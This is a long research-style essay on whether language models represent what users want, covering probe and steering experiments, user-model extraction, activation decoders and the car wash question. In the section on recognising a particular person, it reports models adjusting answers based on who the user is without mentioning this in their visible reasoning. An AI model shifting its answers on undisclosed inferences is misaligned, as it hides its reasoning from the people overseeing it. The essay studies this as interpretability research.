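Each message in the main test has two parts. The opening shows whether the sender just wants to share something or wants a critical assessment. The ending presents the object with "Okay, here it is", its name, and "It works now", or similar wording. The researcher wrote eight different openings for each wish and combined them with 60 objects. Each object's ending is word for word the same whichever wish comes before it.

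The probe reads the hidden state at the last token. Both versions have the same ending, so any difference in that state must come from the opening. But the difference might reflect only particular words in the opening, which a probe could learn to detect. The researcher therefore held out one pair of openings at a time, trained the probe on the other seven, and tested it on the unseen wording. A classifier that only counts words went through the same procedure as a baseline.

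A deliberately careless version of the test shows why this was necessary. When the openings used distinct vocabulary and no wording was held back, the probe scored a perfect 1.00 at every layer. That included layer 6, where the model has done little processing, so the score provides almost no evidence about intent.

With these precautions, the probe still scored 1.00 in all six models, while word counts scored between 0.46 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The probe scored 0.99 in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. This fits the view in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a system trained only on text can learn to model the agent who produced it.

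Word counts are a weak baseline here, however. A classifier that treats every word as an unrelated symbol has almost no information to use when a new opening shares few words with the old ones. Beating it shows that the models group different ways of expressing the same wish, but not that they detect a purpose the sender hasn't stated. In these messages the sender more or less says what they want, so the literal request and the communicative intent coincide.

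The openings also differed in that only those seeking criticism contained a request, so the probe might have detected only that someone was asking for something. To check, the researcher rewrote the recognition openings as requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe still peaked between 0.96 and 1.00 on the four models tested. The score from word counts alone rose to 0.69, because people use different words to ask for celebration and for critique. Neither set of messages rules out both shortcuts, but a probe that relied on only one of them would have failed on one of the sets.

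### When the sender leaves the wish unstated

A harder version of the test replaces the stated wish with a circumstance. The object might be a birthday present, which suggests that the sender wants praise, or a portfolio piece, which suggests that they want criticism. The probe identified the intended wish with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for word counts. This is better evidence than the perfect scores because the sender doesn't ask for either response.

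The labels are still the researcher's judgement of what such senders usually want. Someone who has sewn a birthday present may well want to know whether the seam will hold before wrapping it. A probe trained on these labels learns the usual assumption about presents, and its score doesn't measure whether the model would recognise an exception like this one.

Tone could also explain the probe's accuracy. People tend to write warmly about presents and more coolly about portfolios, so a probe could do well by measuring warmth. Separating tone from intent requires warm messages from people who want criticism and cool ones from people who want recognition. When the researcher controlled for warmth, the probe could still find the intent but transferred less well than in the main test, so some of its accuracy on unstated wishes probably comes from tone.

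The researcher also tested two other pairs of wishes. The first compared wanting to vent with wanting a solution. The probe scored 1.00 and 0.97 on the two models tested, but word counts alone reached 0.79 because it is hard to ask to vent without using words that reveal the wish. The second compared wanting a difficulty heard with wanting it solved, and the model had to infer the wish. Word counts scored only 0.57 on this pair, and the probe scored 0.71 to 0.86. The models carry some information about this wish, but much less reliably than about a stated wish for praise.

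Earlier researchers had used similar methods on characters in stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories such as one about a barista who fills a jug with oat milk and doesn't see a colleague swap it for almond milk. Probes found no usable information about the barista's mistaken belief in most of the components tested, but probes on a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Steering raised the model's score on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its score somewhat when the character's belief was true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, later traced how a model retrieves the relevant belief when a question calls for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant changes in wording alter models'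 representations of other people's beliefs, while their representations of what is true in the story are fairly stable.

### Representing an intent and acting on it

The researcher then looked at the models' replies to 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition. A reply honoured the wish if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback, criticism or help. The table shows how often each model did so by default and when the researcher steered it with a "wants recognition" vector.

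| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had much room to improve, and their gains were larger than chance would explain. Model size does not account for the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini did best and is one of the smallest models in the table. The researcher had also planned to check whether the models that honoured the wish stored the intent in a direction closer to the one that drives their replies, but the measurements showed no clear pattern.

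The size of the measured gap depends on what counts as honouring the wish. The main scores were based on a list of phrases that offer feedback. A second method, which compared the meaning of each reply with sample replies, put Qwen2.5-7B's default rate at 90% instead of 60%. The two methods disagreed mostly over warm replies that also offered tips, such as one that began "That's fantastic!" The stricter score fits the definition better, but many people who share a finished project would be happy with congratulations and a tip.

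**Finding a vector that works.** The researcher first tried the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of message, at the layer where the probe did best. This vector separated the messages but did not change the replies as intended. Using the probe's weights at a later layer worked. On Qwen2.5-3B, half the full dose raised the rate from 65% to 82%, and the full dose raised it to 98%. The replies became incoherent at one and a half times the full dose.

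Picking the layer with the best result can make steering look more effective than it is. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researcher chose the layer and dose on some messages and measured the effect on others. On those other messages, the rate rose from 70% to 100% for Qwen and from 53% to 87% for Llama. For the other four models, the researcher chose the layer on the same messages used to measure the effect, so those figures may overstate it.

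In a layer-by-layer comparison of two models, probes could read the sender's intent at earlier layers than those where steering clearly changed the results. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe read the intent perfectly by layer 24. Steering at that layer left the rate at 67%, about where it started, whereas steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.99 at layer 10, and steering had a clear effect from layer 14. One reading is that the model computes the intent but doesn't pass it to the part of the computation that composes the reply. But the same order might appear for information that models do use, and the researcher did not test this. Disabling single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, did not locate the problem; disabling the most effective one changed one reply in sixteen.

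On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about the sender's wish raised the rate from 65% to 93%, close to what steering achieved. A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered it to 45%. The researcher attributes the drop to the model treating the vague instruction as permission to help. The result comes from one small model and one wording, and the margins of error for 65% and 45% overlap slightly. Still, it suggests that asking a model to think about what someone wants can make it help more even when the person wanted less help.

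### How far the causal evidence goes

Information that a probe can read may play no part in what a model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The vector that separated the two kinds of message but failed to steer them may have consisted mostly of features that matter only to a probe.

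Sometimes no steering vector works. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a probe to recognise wrong answers to medical questions that the model usually gets right, then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from them. None improved its accuracy. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, against 66.7% for always giving the more common answer, so steering had little information to use. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a closer parallel to the praise experiment. They probed models for whether a question was too hard to answer reliably without a calculator or a search engine. Most of the models' wrong decisions about using these tools arose after the hidden states already contained that information.

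The praise experiment also has to rule out chance, because a vector can look meaningful by accident. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Their direction scored up to 0.81 on the examples used to find it, where 0.5 is guessing. On new questions, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55 for the two models. They recommend testing on whole held-out questions, comparing the result with shuffled labels, and confirming that the same method can find a direction known to exist.

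The praise experiment does fairly well by these standards. The researcher held out whole phrasings, shuffled the labels and compared the steering vector with 48 random vectors of the same length. On 24 messages, steering towards criticism instead of recognition produced 14 more replies with feedback in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 more in Qwen2.5-7B. The most effective random vectors produced differences of 13 and 15, so the steering vector beat all of them by only one message on each model.

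In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector probably does more than make replies open with congratulations, since steering had the same effect after the researcher deleted the first sentence of every reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect faded as replies grew longer. When the researcher steered this model towards recognition, 3 of 24 replies contained feedback within the first 45 tokens, and 17 of 24 did within the first 100. Steering may have delayed the unwanted feedback in the 3B model more than it prevented it.

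When the researcher also added the "wants recognition" vector for senders who had explicitly asked for blunt criticism, the models usually gave praise instead. The share of replies that contained feedback fell from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from about 80% to about 10% in the two smaller Qwen models.

This result fits two explanations. The vector may represent the sender's intent, in which case adding it makes the model treat the sender as wanting recognition, whatever the message says. Or the vector may simply suppress feedback. To separate these explanations, the researcher estimated a direction from the replies alone, based on whether they contained feedback, and found it nearly at right angles to the intent direction. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively, because the estimate was noisy and vectors that point in different directions can still affect replies in similar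 ways. Under either explanation, a developer could not safely leave such a vector on.

Steering also failed its test on the difference between people who wanted a difficulty heard and people who wanted it solved. It changed the number of replies offering solutions by 6 in one model and 11 in another, while random vectors changed it by as much as 19 and 16. Even without steering, the models' replies depended only weakly on this wish. Qwen2.5-3B offered solutions to 50% of the people who wanted them and 32% of those who did not. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain information about this wish, but gives no evidence that the direction the probe found influences the reply.

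These mixed results make a single internal direction for "what the person wants" seem unlikely. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, where they trained probes to predict whether a model would obey an instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords. Their best probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but close to chance on new kinds. The direction they found was also more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the instruction was. A probe for praise and criticism may likewise reveal little about other wishes.

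### Beyond small models and templates

All six models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the assistants most people use now. The researcher also tested a seventh, Qwen2.5-32B, but did not steer it. Its probe score for stated wishes was 0.99, and it honoured 78% of wishes for recognition by default. The same researcher wrote the messages, chose the labels and built the scoring, and two volunteers helped check the replies. A probe trained on the templates correctly classified 23 freely written messages, including one about a first five-kilometre run, but the researcher wrote those too.

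Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied real messages, including requests for personal advice and posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong. They had models rate what each user was looking for, such as emotional support or information, and trained probes to predict the ratings from the hidden states of two Llama models. In the larger one, with 70 billion parameters, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in ratings of emotional support. Steering towards the assumption that a user wanted support or validation made the replies more validating. So probes can read this kind of information from messages that don't follow a template, and in a larger model, and the information can influence replies.

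These ratings came from language models, which can be wrong about what a user wants. Cheng and colleagues showed two groups of people questions that hint at a wish for reassurance, to test how much expectations depend on who is answering. In one group, 94% thought that someone asking another person the question wanted reassurance or comfort, but only 58% of the other group said they would mainly expect that from an AI system. The models' ratings were closer to the first group's. A model could therefore represent a user's intent clearly and act on it faithfully, but still give many users the wrong kind of answer.

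This points to a different cause of bad replies from the one in the praise experiment, where the model identified the sender's intent correctly but did not act on it. Both causes can be present at once, and telling them apart requires knowing what the sender wanted from a source other than a model. The correlation between a model's assumptions and its replies may also be weaker than first reported. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between rating a user as seeking emotional support and giving a validating reply. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the comparison with another model on 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of 0.31.

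For larger models, the best evidence so far comes from replies alone. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on 230 invented requests for advice. When the user wanted only empathy, the worst model offered unrequested solutions 41.9% of the time. Some models that often made this mistake almost never made the opposite one of comforting a user who needed practical help. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models are much better at judging whether a reply suits a situation than at writing one that does. Both results are consistent with models representing an intent but failing to act on it. However, neither study looked inside the models, so some of the failures could come from misreading the user.

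If the model already has the information, training should be able to close much of the gap. Ariel and Laban compared versions of one open model, OLMo-2, from successive stages of training, using requests from distressed users who also faced a practical obstacle. After training on example answers, the model gave comfort instead of substance in 52.3% of cases. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, that fell to 13.8%. Probing the same versions for the user's goal would show whether the later training improved how well the model represents that goal or only how well it uses what it already represented.

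### From intent to reflective want

A model that always detected and honoured a wish for praise could still serve people badly. The woman with the resignation letter may want encouragement to send it, but she would want to wait if she knew that her manager was leaving. A vector that made the chatbot more responsive to her communicative intent would make it more likely to encourage her to send the letter. In terms of the earlier example with 1,000 labels, her intent is close to what she would say if asked now.

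A probe trained on the praise experiment's messages could be detecting either the sender's intent or what the sender would want on reflection, because the two never conflict in those messages. The person with the birthday present presumably wants admiration now and would still endorse that wish later, and the person with the portfolio piece would stand by the wish for criticism.

Researchers could separate present intent from reflective want by writing a new set of messages that crosses the two. Ariel and Laban crossed emotional distress with practical obstacles this way, so that some users had both, some had one and some had neither. In the new set, a man might share a wedding speech the evening before he gives it, with an opening sentence that asks for either praise or criticism. He would then mention how a friend responded to his last speech and how he feels about that now.

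| What the friend did last time | How he feels about it now | What he would probably endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the speech | Glad | Criticism |
| Criticised the speech | Wishes the friend had only praised it | Praise |
| Only praised the speech | Glad | Praise |
| Only praised the speech | Wishes the friend had criticised it | Criticism |

Each row has two versions, one for each thing he might ask for tonight, and all eight messages end with the same words. What he would want on reflection matches his request in four messages and conflicts with it in the other four. A probe that detects only the request would therefore score 50% on the last column, as would one that detects only what the friend did or only how he feels about it.

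The table has another useful property. A simple linear probe can't work out the last column by combining the two facts about the friend, even if the model stores each of them clearly. Let a be 1 if the friend criticised the speech and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the man is glad and 0 if not. The probe predicts criticism when

w₁a + w₂b + c > 0

Getting the first and last rows right requires w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Getting the middle rows right requires w₁ + c < 0 and w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. The two sums can't both be true, so if a linear probe succeeded on new wordings and new kinds of work, the model itself must have combined the facts. Researchers would have to vary the wording of the regrets widely, because a sentence such as "I wish she had criticised it" comes close to stating the answer.

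They could then test whether the model uses the information. If it does, changing what the man says about the last speech while keeping tonight's request the same should change the reply. If he asks for praise but regrets getting only praise last time, the model could avoid overruling him by admiring the speech and asking whether he wants to hear about one problem while he can still fix it. Steering along the reflective direction, but not the intent direction, should make such a question more likely.

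The last column would still be a guess about this man. His regret over one speech is evidence about what he would endorse for the next, but he may have changed since, or this audience may be kinder. To get more reliable labels, researchers would have to ask real senders after the event which reply they were glad to have received.

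## What models infer about the person they are talking to

The probe for praise or criticism looked for one wish at a time. People reveal much more in a conversation, such as where they live, how much they know about the subject and whether they mean harm. A language model's user model is what it infers about the person it is talking to, and a developer hoping to find what someone would want on reflection would probably start there. Two teams have tried to extract whole user models from hidden states, and both could read and change them. Neither looked for reflective wants, but their results show the problems such a search would face.

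### Beliefs that show in a model's answers

Suppose someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that answers in euros has treated them as French, though they never said so. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call this a revealed belief, something about the user that the model's answers take for granted. A revealed belief can be false and still shape the advice the person gets. To measure one, the researchers add a question whose answer depends on the attribute being tested, such as where to renew a driving licence. They then sample several replies and have another language model judge what each reply assumes.

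A team at Transluce, a research organisation, trained decoders to read what a model has inferred about its user. A decoder is a language model that takes in another model's hidden states together with a question, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user, and answers in words. For training data, the team chose 80 categories of attribute, each with 3 to 20 possible values. In one example, a system prompt (background instructions that the user doesn't see) states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat each day. The team kept only the examples in which the model's reply reflected the stated attribute, which left 78,964 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 109,514 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The decoder received the hidden states from the user's question but not those from the system prompt, so it couldn't copy the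 stated attribute.

Asking a model is a simpler way to learn what it infers. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had stated their gender in a survey. For the smaller Llama, the decoder was right about gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking directly. This advantage was largely confined to gender. Asking often worked well for other attributes, especially with a list of options, and the researchers suggest that gender is more controversial for a model to state. For the larger Llama, asking was right about gender only 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a list of options. The decoder was right 47% of the time, which is still low for an attribute on which most people give one of two answers.

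The decoder for the smaller model matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, more often than it matched the survey. This is what should happen if the decoder reads the model rather than the person. But the team struggled to find questions that revealed a belief without creating one. When they asked the model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Asking for a mock encyclopedia entry and a mock obituary worked for gender on the smaller model, but the team found nothing suitable for the other attributes or for the larger model. A model's belief about what a person would want on reflection would be even harder to measure, because the answer would have to depend on that belief without the question suggesting it.

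To test whether the information the decoder reads affects the model's answers, the team adjusted the hidden states in 20 small steps until the decoder changed its answer, for instance from Switzerland to Lebanon. The original model then replied from the adjusted states. When the decoder read every layer, the model's own assumption usually changed too. When it read only a middle layer, the decoder's answer changed but the model's replies changed much less. Both versions of the decoder read attributes about equally well, so a decoder's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much these adjustments would change the model's replies, as it had been with praise and criticism.

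The team also traced the model's assumption that a user came from France, India or South Korea to between 8 and 26 neurons (individual units in the network) for each country. Strengthening these neurons changed the model's answers, and the decoder's readings changed with them, even though the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. The words of the conversation stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the decoder was reading the model's state.

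### A user model in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed the user model into one short vector instead of using a decoder to read each attribute separately. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 58,000 conversations. Slightly under half were real chats, and the rest were prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

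They first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, such as whether the user is seeking truth, confirmation or persuasion. They vary the wording, rotate the order of the options and average the probabilities to get a distribution b over the possible answers for each attribute.

Training then uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, both frozen so that their weights never change. The teacher reads the conversation, while the student sees only a question about the user. A trainable matrix A turns the teacher's hidden state at the last token into the user vector v:

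v = A h_teacher

This reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. A second trainable matrix, B, expands the user vector to full length again, and the researchers add the result to the student's hidden state:

h′_student = h_student + B v

The student answers the question, which gives a second distribution, b̂. Training adjusts A and B to bring b̂ close to b, by minimising the average over conversations and attributes of

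D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reads the resignation letter and puts 70% on confirmation, 20% on truth and 10% on persuasion. A student with no information might give each option a third, for a divergence of about 0.30. If the added vector shifts the student's probabilities to 60%, 25% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The student is never given the letter, so anything it gets right about this particular woman must come from the 128 numbers.

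Probes could predict the model's opinions from the user vector almost as well as from the full hidden state. They scored 0.66 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the full hidden state and 0.32 for random vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the user vector changed the model's answer about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an equally strong push on the hidden state and 13% for a random push. The differences were smaller in the other two models. However, steering also changed 37% of the answers about attributes the researchers weren't trying to alter.

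### How close the attributes come to wants

Most of the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues chose describe the person's circumstances or manner, including income, education, emotional state and trust in AI. Two are closer to wants: whether the person's intent is good or bad, and whether they seek truth, confirmation or persuasion. The second resembles the difference between wanting criticism and wanting praise. Both concern what the person wants from the current conversation. The woman with the letter might seek confirmation tonight and wish next month that someone had disagreed with her, and none of the attributes would cover that later wish.

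Choi and colleagues mention something like a reflective want as a standard for judging when a model should adapt to its user. They suggest that adapting is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. But they don't try to determine from the model's hidden states whether a user would endorse it.

Holmov and colleagues found that a model's inference about whether a user means well affects its response even when the request stays the same. But the models barely separated this inference from three others: whether the user trusts AI, tolerates its mistakes, and is conversational rather than hostile. The directions for these four traits had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The models may therefore represent a well-meaning person who distrusts AI somewhat like a person who means harm. Whether the user seeks truth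 or confirmation was not part of this group of traits.

Some of this overlap may come from the data. If the models describe the people behind the provocative prompts as ill-intentioned, distrustful, intolerant and hostile all at once, each direction will partly reflect the difference between those prompts and ordinary chats. Repeating the measurement on ordinary chats alone, including many from polite sceptics, would show how much of the overlap remains.

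The same thing could happen with what a person asks for and what they would want on reflection, since the two usually agree. A developer who steered the model towards one would then also move it towards the other.

### Stated facts and natural conversation

Researchers often create data for probes by having the user state the attribute outright. Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 examples this way, placing a sentence such as "I don't really trust AI answers" before an unrelated task. They compared probes trained on these statements with probes trained on natural conversations, using a measure on which guessing would score about 0.34.

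| Hidden states used to train the probe | Score on explicit statements | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the test's design. The researchers tested the probes on new tasks but, unlike in the praise experiment, reused the same four phrasings of each statement. The right answer for explicit statements is also what the sentence says about the user, whereas for natural conversations it is the model's own opinion. Even allowing for this, the drop to 0.39–0.43 is large, and scores fell much less when probes trained on natural conversations were tested on explicit statements.

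People rarely state their wants in the words a researcher would put in a template. A probe trained on messages that say "I want encouragement" could easily miss the same want in someone who asks, "Does this read all right?" The problem would be worse for a probe of reflective wants, since people often don't know what they would want on reflection and so can't state it.

### The model's opinion and the person

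In the natural conversations, no user reported their own attributes. The labels are the model's answers about the user, so a score of 0.70 measures how well a probe predicts those answers. If the model wrongly infers that the woman is seeking confirmation, a perfect probe will reproduce the error. This suits Holmov and colleagues, who study what the model infers, but their method can't show what the person wants.

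The labels also vary with how the researchers ask. Across different wordings and orders of the options, the models gave their most common answer about three-quarters of the time on average. When the researchers averaged the user vectors, all three models had a similar default user: a middle-income European man who was apolitical, in a neutral mood and well-intentioned. The models also represented the differences between users in similar ways. This agreement is weak evidence that the representations are accurate, because models trained on similar text can share the same stereotypes. The default also fits many real users badly.

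A researcher could extend the method to reflective wants by adding a question about what the person would want after learning more and thinking it over. The resulting vector would show whether the model's opinion about this has a separate direction from its opinion about what the person is asking for. The plan to aim an AI at reflective wants requires that separation. To learn whether the model's opinion is right, the researcher would need to hear from the person later. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the model's own answers couldn't settle the 50 questions on which the two candidates differ.

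### Decoders that answer from background knowledge

A decoder that answers in words is itself a language model, so its answers may come from its own general knowledge instead of from the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of decoder that Choi and colleagues use. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.64 on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text.

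They then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When the details fitted the stereotypes associated with each person's name, the decoder gave the right country for 72% of them. When they shuffled the details so that names no longer helped, it was right for 3%. When they made up both the names and the details, it was right for none, although the model it was decoding had learned the answers.

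Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They trained a decoder on made-up people and gave it hidden states from a model that had never encountered them. An accurate decoder should have found no information about these people in the hidden states, but this one gave the correct favourite food 45% of the time, from at most ten possibilities. It must have been using facts from its own training.

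This criticism applies only partly to Transluce's decoder, whose readings changed when the team strengthened particular neurons without changing the text. But in real conversations, a decoder could infer a user's gender from the topics they discuss. Because the decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads, the two would often infer the same gender, and the decoder would seem to have read the model's belief. Similarly, a decoder asked what the woman would want on reflection might report what people in her position usually want.

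Describing a model's hidden state without asking a specific question about it removes one source of guessing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. When it answered one message in Russian, the descriptions had repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was really Russian, before any plausible clue appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original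 language. The descriptions had revealed a wrong inference about the user that affected the model's answer, and the training data independently supported that reading.

The details in such descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of these systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When the researchers repeated the training on three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Even so, another language model that saw only the descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text correctly, so the descriptions do contain real information.

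Checking claims against the text would not work well for reflective wants. If a description correctly reported that the model expects the woman to have second thoughts, her message would not support that claim, so the check would wrongly classify it as made up.

Better training and confidence estimates help a little. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made decoders more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested whether decoders could recover a secret word trained into a model. When the decoder answered in free text, agreement across 20 sampled answers gave the best estimate of whether it was right. However, a decoder that always falls back on the same stereotype will also give consistent answers, even when they are wrong.

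### Recognising a particular person

Larger models can infer more about some users because their training data included text about them. In Transluce's *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, a programming assistant that gives the model the user's email address. They supplied 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks, such as estimating the model's own chance of solving a difficult problem, were unrelated to the user's identity.

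Claude's answers still varied with the user. Its estimate of its chance of solving the problem was on average 1.5 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary users. Its confidence that it would act as it had just said in an ethical dilemma was 1.4 points lower for these figures, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Reported confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

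In the main Claude experiments, the visible reasoning referred to recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. Such references were far more common in some older models, but they appeared in under 3% of cases for the newest GPT and Claude models in the comparison, even where those models' answers changed.

These results are about who the user is rather than what the user wants, and most of the shifts are small. But they show that a model can infer something about a user and change its answer without mentioning the inference in its reasoning. A model might do the same with what it infers a user wants, which is a good reason to keep studying hidden states even though current decoders are flawed. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names may not predict how a model treats real people it recognises, and most tests of what models infer about wants use invented people.

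### Training on simulated mental states

Training might help if models lack information about a user's goals, or have it and don't use it. But examples of good replies to unstated wants are hard to find. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates them by simulation. A language model writes a mental state for an imaginary user and updates it at every turn. The state includes the user's values, mood and unresolved goals, and its template has fields for a long-term goal, a short-term intent and any tension between competing wants. The simulator uses this state to write the user's next message. An assistant called the Oracle also sees the state and uses it to write a reply. The student model then trains on the Oracle's replies but sees only the conversation.

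The student can't learn more about a user's state than the conversation reveals. If x is the visible conversation, s the hidden mental state and y the reply, the best the student can do is to match

q̄(y | x) = Σₛ q(s | x) q(y | x, s)

This is the Oracle's behaviour averaged over all the states that could produce the same words. Suppose 70% of the simulated users who send a letter like the woman's want encouragement, and the other 30% hope someone will talk them out of it. The Oracle gives each group the right reply. The student, which can't tell the groups apart, learns to give the two kinds of reply in roughly those proportions. It may also get little practice in asking which group a user belongs to, because the Oracle already has that information.

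Training on 8,244 examples raised three small models' scores on a test of whether their replies follow preferences from earlier in a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.5% to 65.4%, Qwen2.5-7B from 23.4% to 56.8%, and OLMo-3-7B by 26.6 points. The training had mixed effects on reasoning about other people's beliefs. On BigToM, a set of short stories in which a character may or may not know what has happened, Llama improved by 24.8 points and Qwen by 13.0 points at working out what the character believed, but OLMo got worse by 8.2 points. GPT-5-mini, a more capable commercial model, scored 90.8% on following preferences and 93.5% on the BigToM belief questions without this training, so stronger models may have less to gain from it.

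Wang and colleagues also trained Llama separately on the two kinds of example in their data. Training on questions and answers about users raised its score on a multiple-choice test of personal preferences from 23.9% to 38.6%, but its score for following preferences in its replies fell slightly, to 22.7%. Training on the Oracle's conversations raised the score for following preferences to 66.0% but barely changed the multiple-choice score. So learning to answer questions about a user did not teach the model to act on the answers, which is the same gap that appeared with praise and criticism.

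All of these tests use preferences that the user has stated or hinted at, and none measures what a person would endorse on reflection. Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of the simulated conversations, but they checked whether the replies suited the simulated state, not whether real people think that way. Wang and colleagues also did not examine the student's hidden states, so the training may have improved its inferences about the user or only its use of what it had already inferred.

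The simulated states could help answer that question because they provide labels that don't come from the student's own opinions. Researchers could select conversations in which the user's short-term intent conflicts with a long-term goal, then fit a separate probe for each, both before and after the student is trained. If the probes could detect only the intent before training but both afterwards, the training would have added information about long-term goals to the student's model of the user. Those goals would still belong to characters written by a language model, so the next step would be to try the same probes on conversations with people who had explained their goals themselves.

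## The car wash question: missing the purpose behind a question

Models can miss the point of a question even when the person states the goal. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, recounts that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. The user asked for a choice between walking and driving, but his goal was a clean car, and he left unstated only that the car had to be at the car wash.

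Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models later that month. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported that 42 said walk when asked once. When each model was asked ten times, five always said drive, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% said drive.

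Some people blamed the question for being unclear, but most of those 10,000 people answered it correctly. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that failed were typically small or had "thinking" switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem. Opper's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten and the ordinary version never was, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was.

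The reasoning behind a few right answers had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

### How distance competes with the goal

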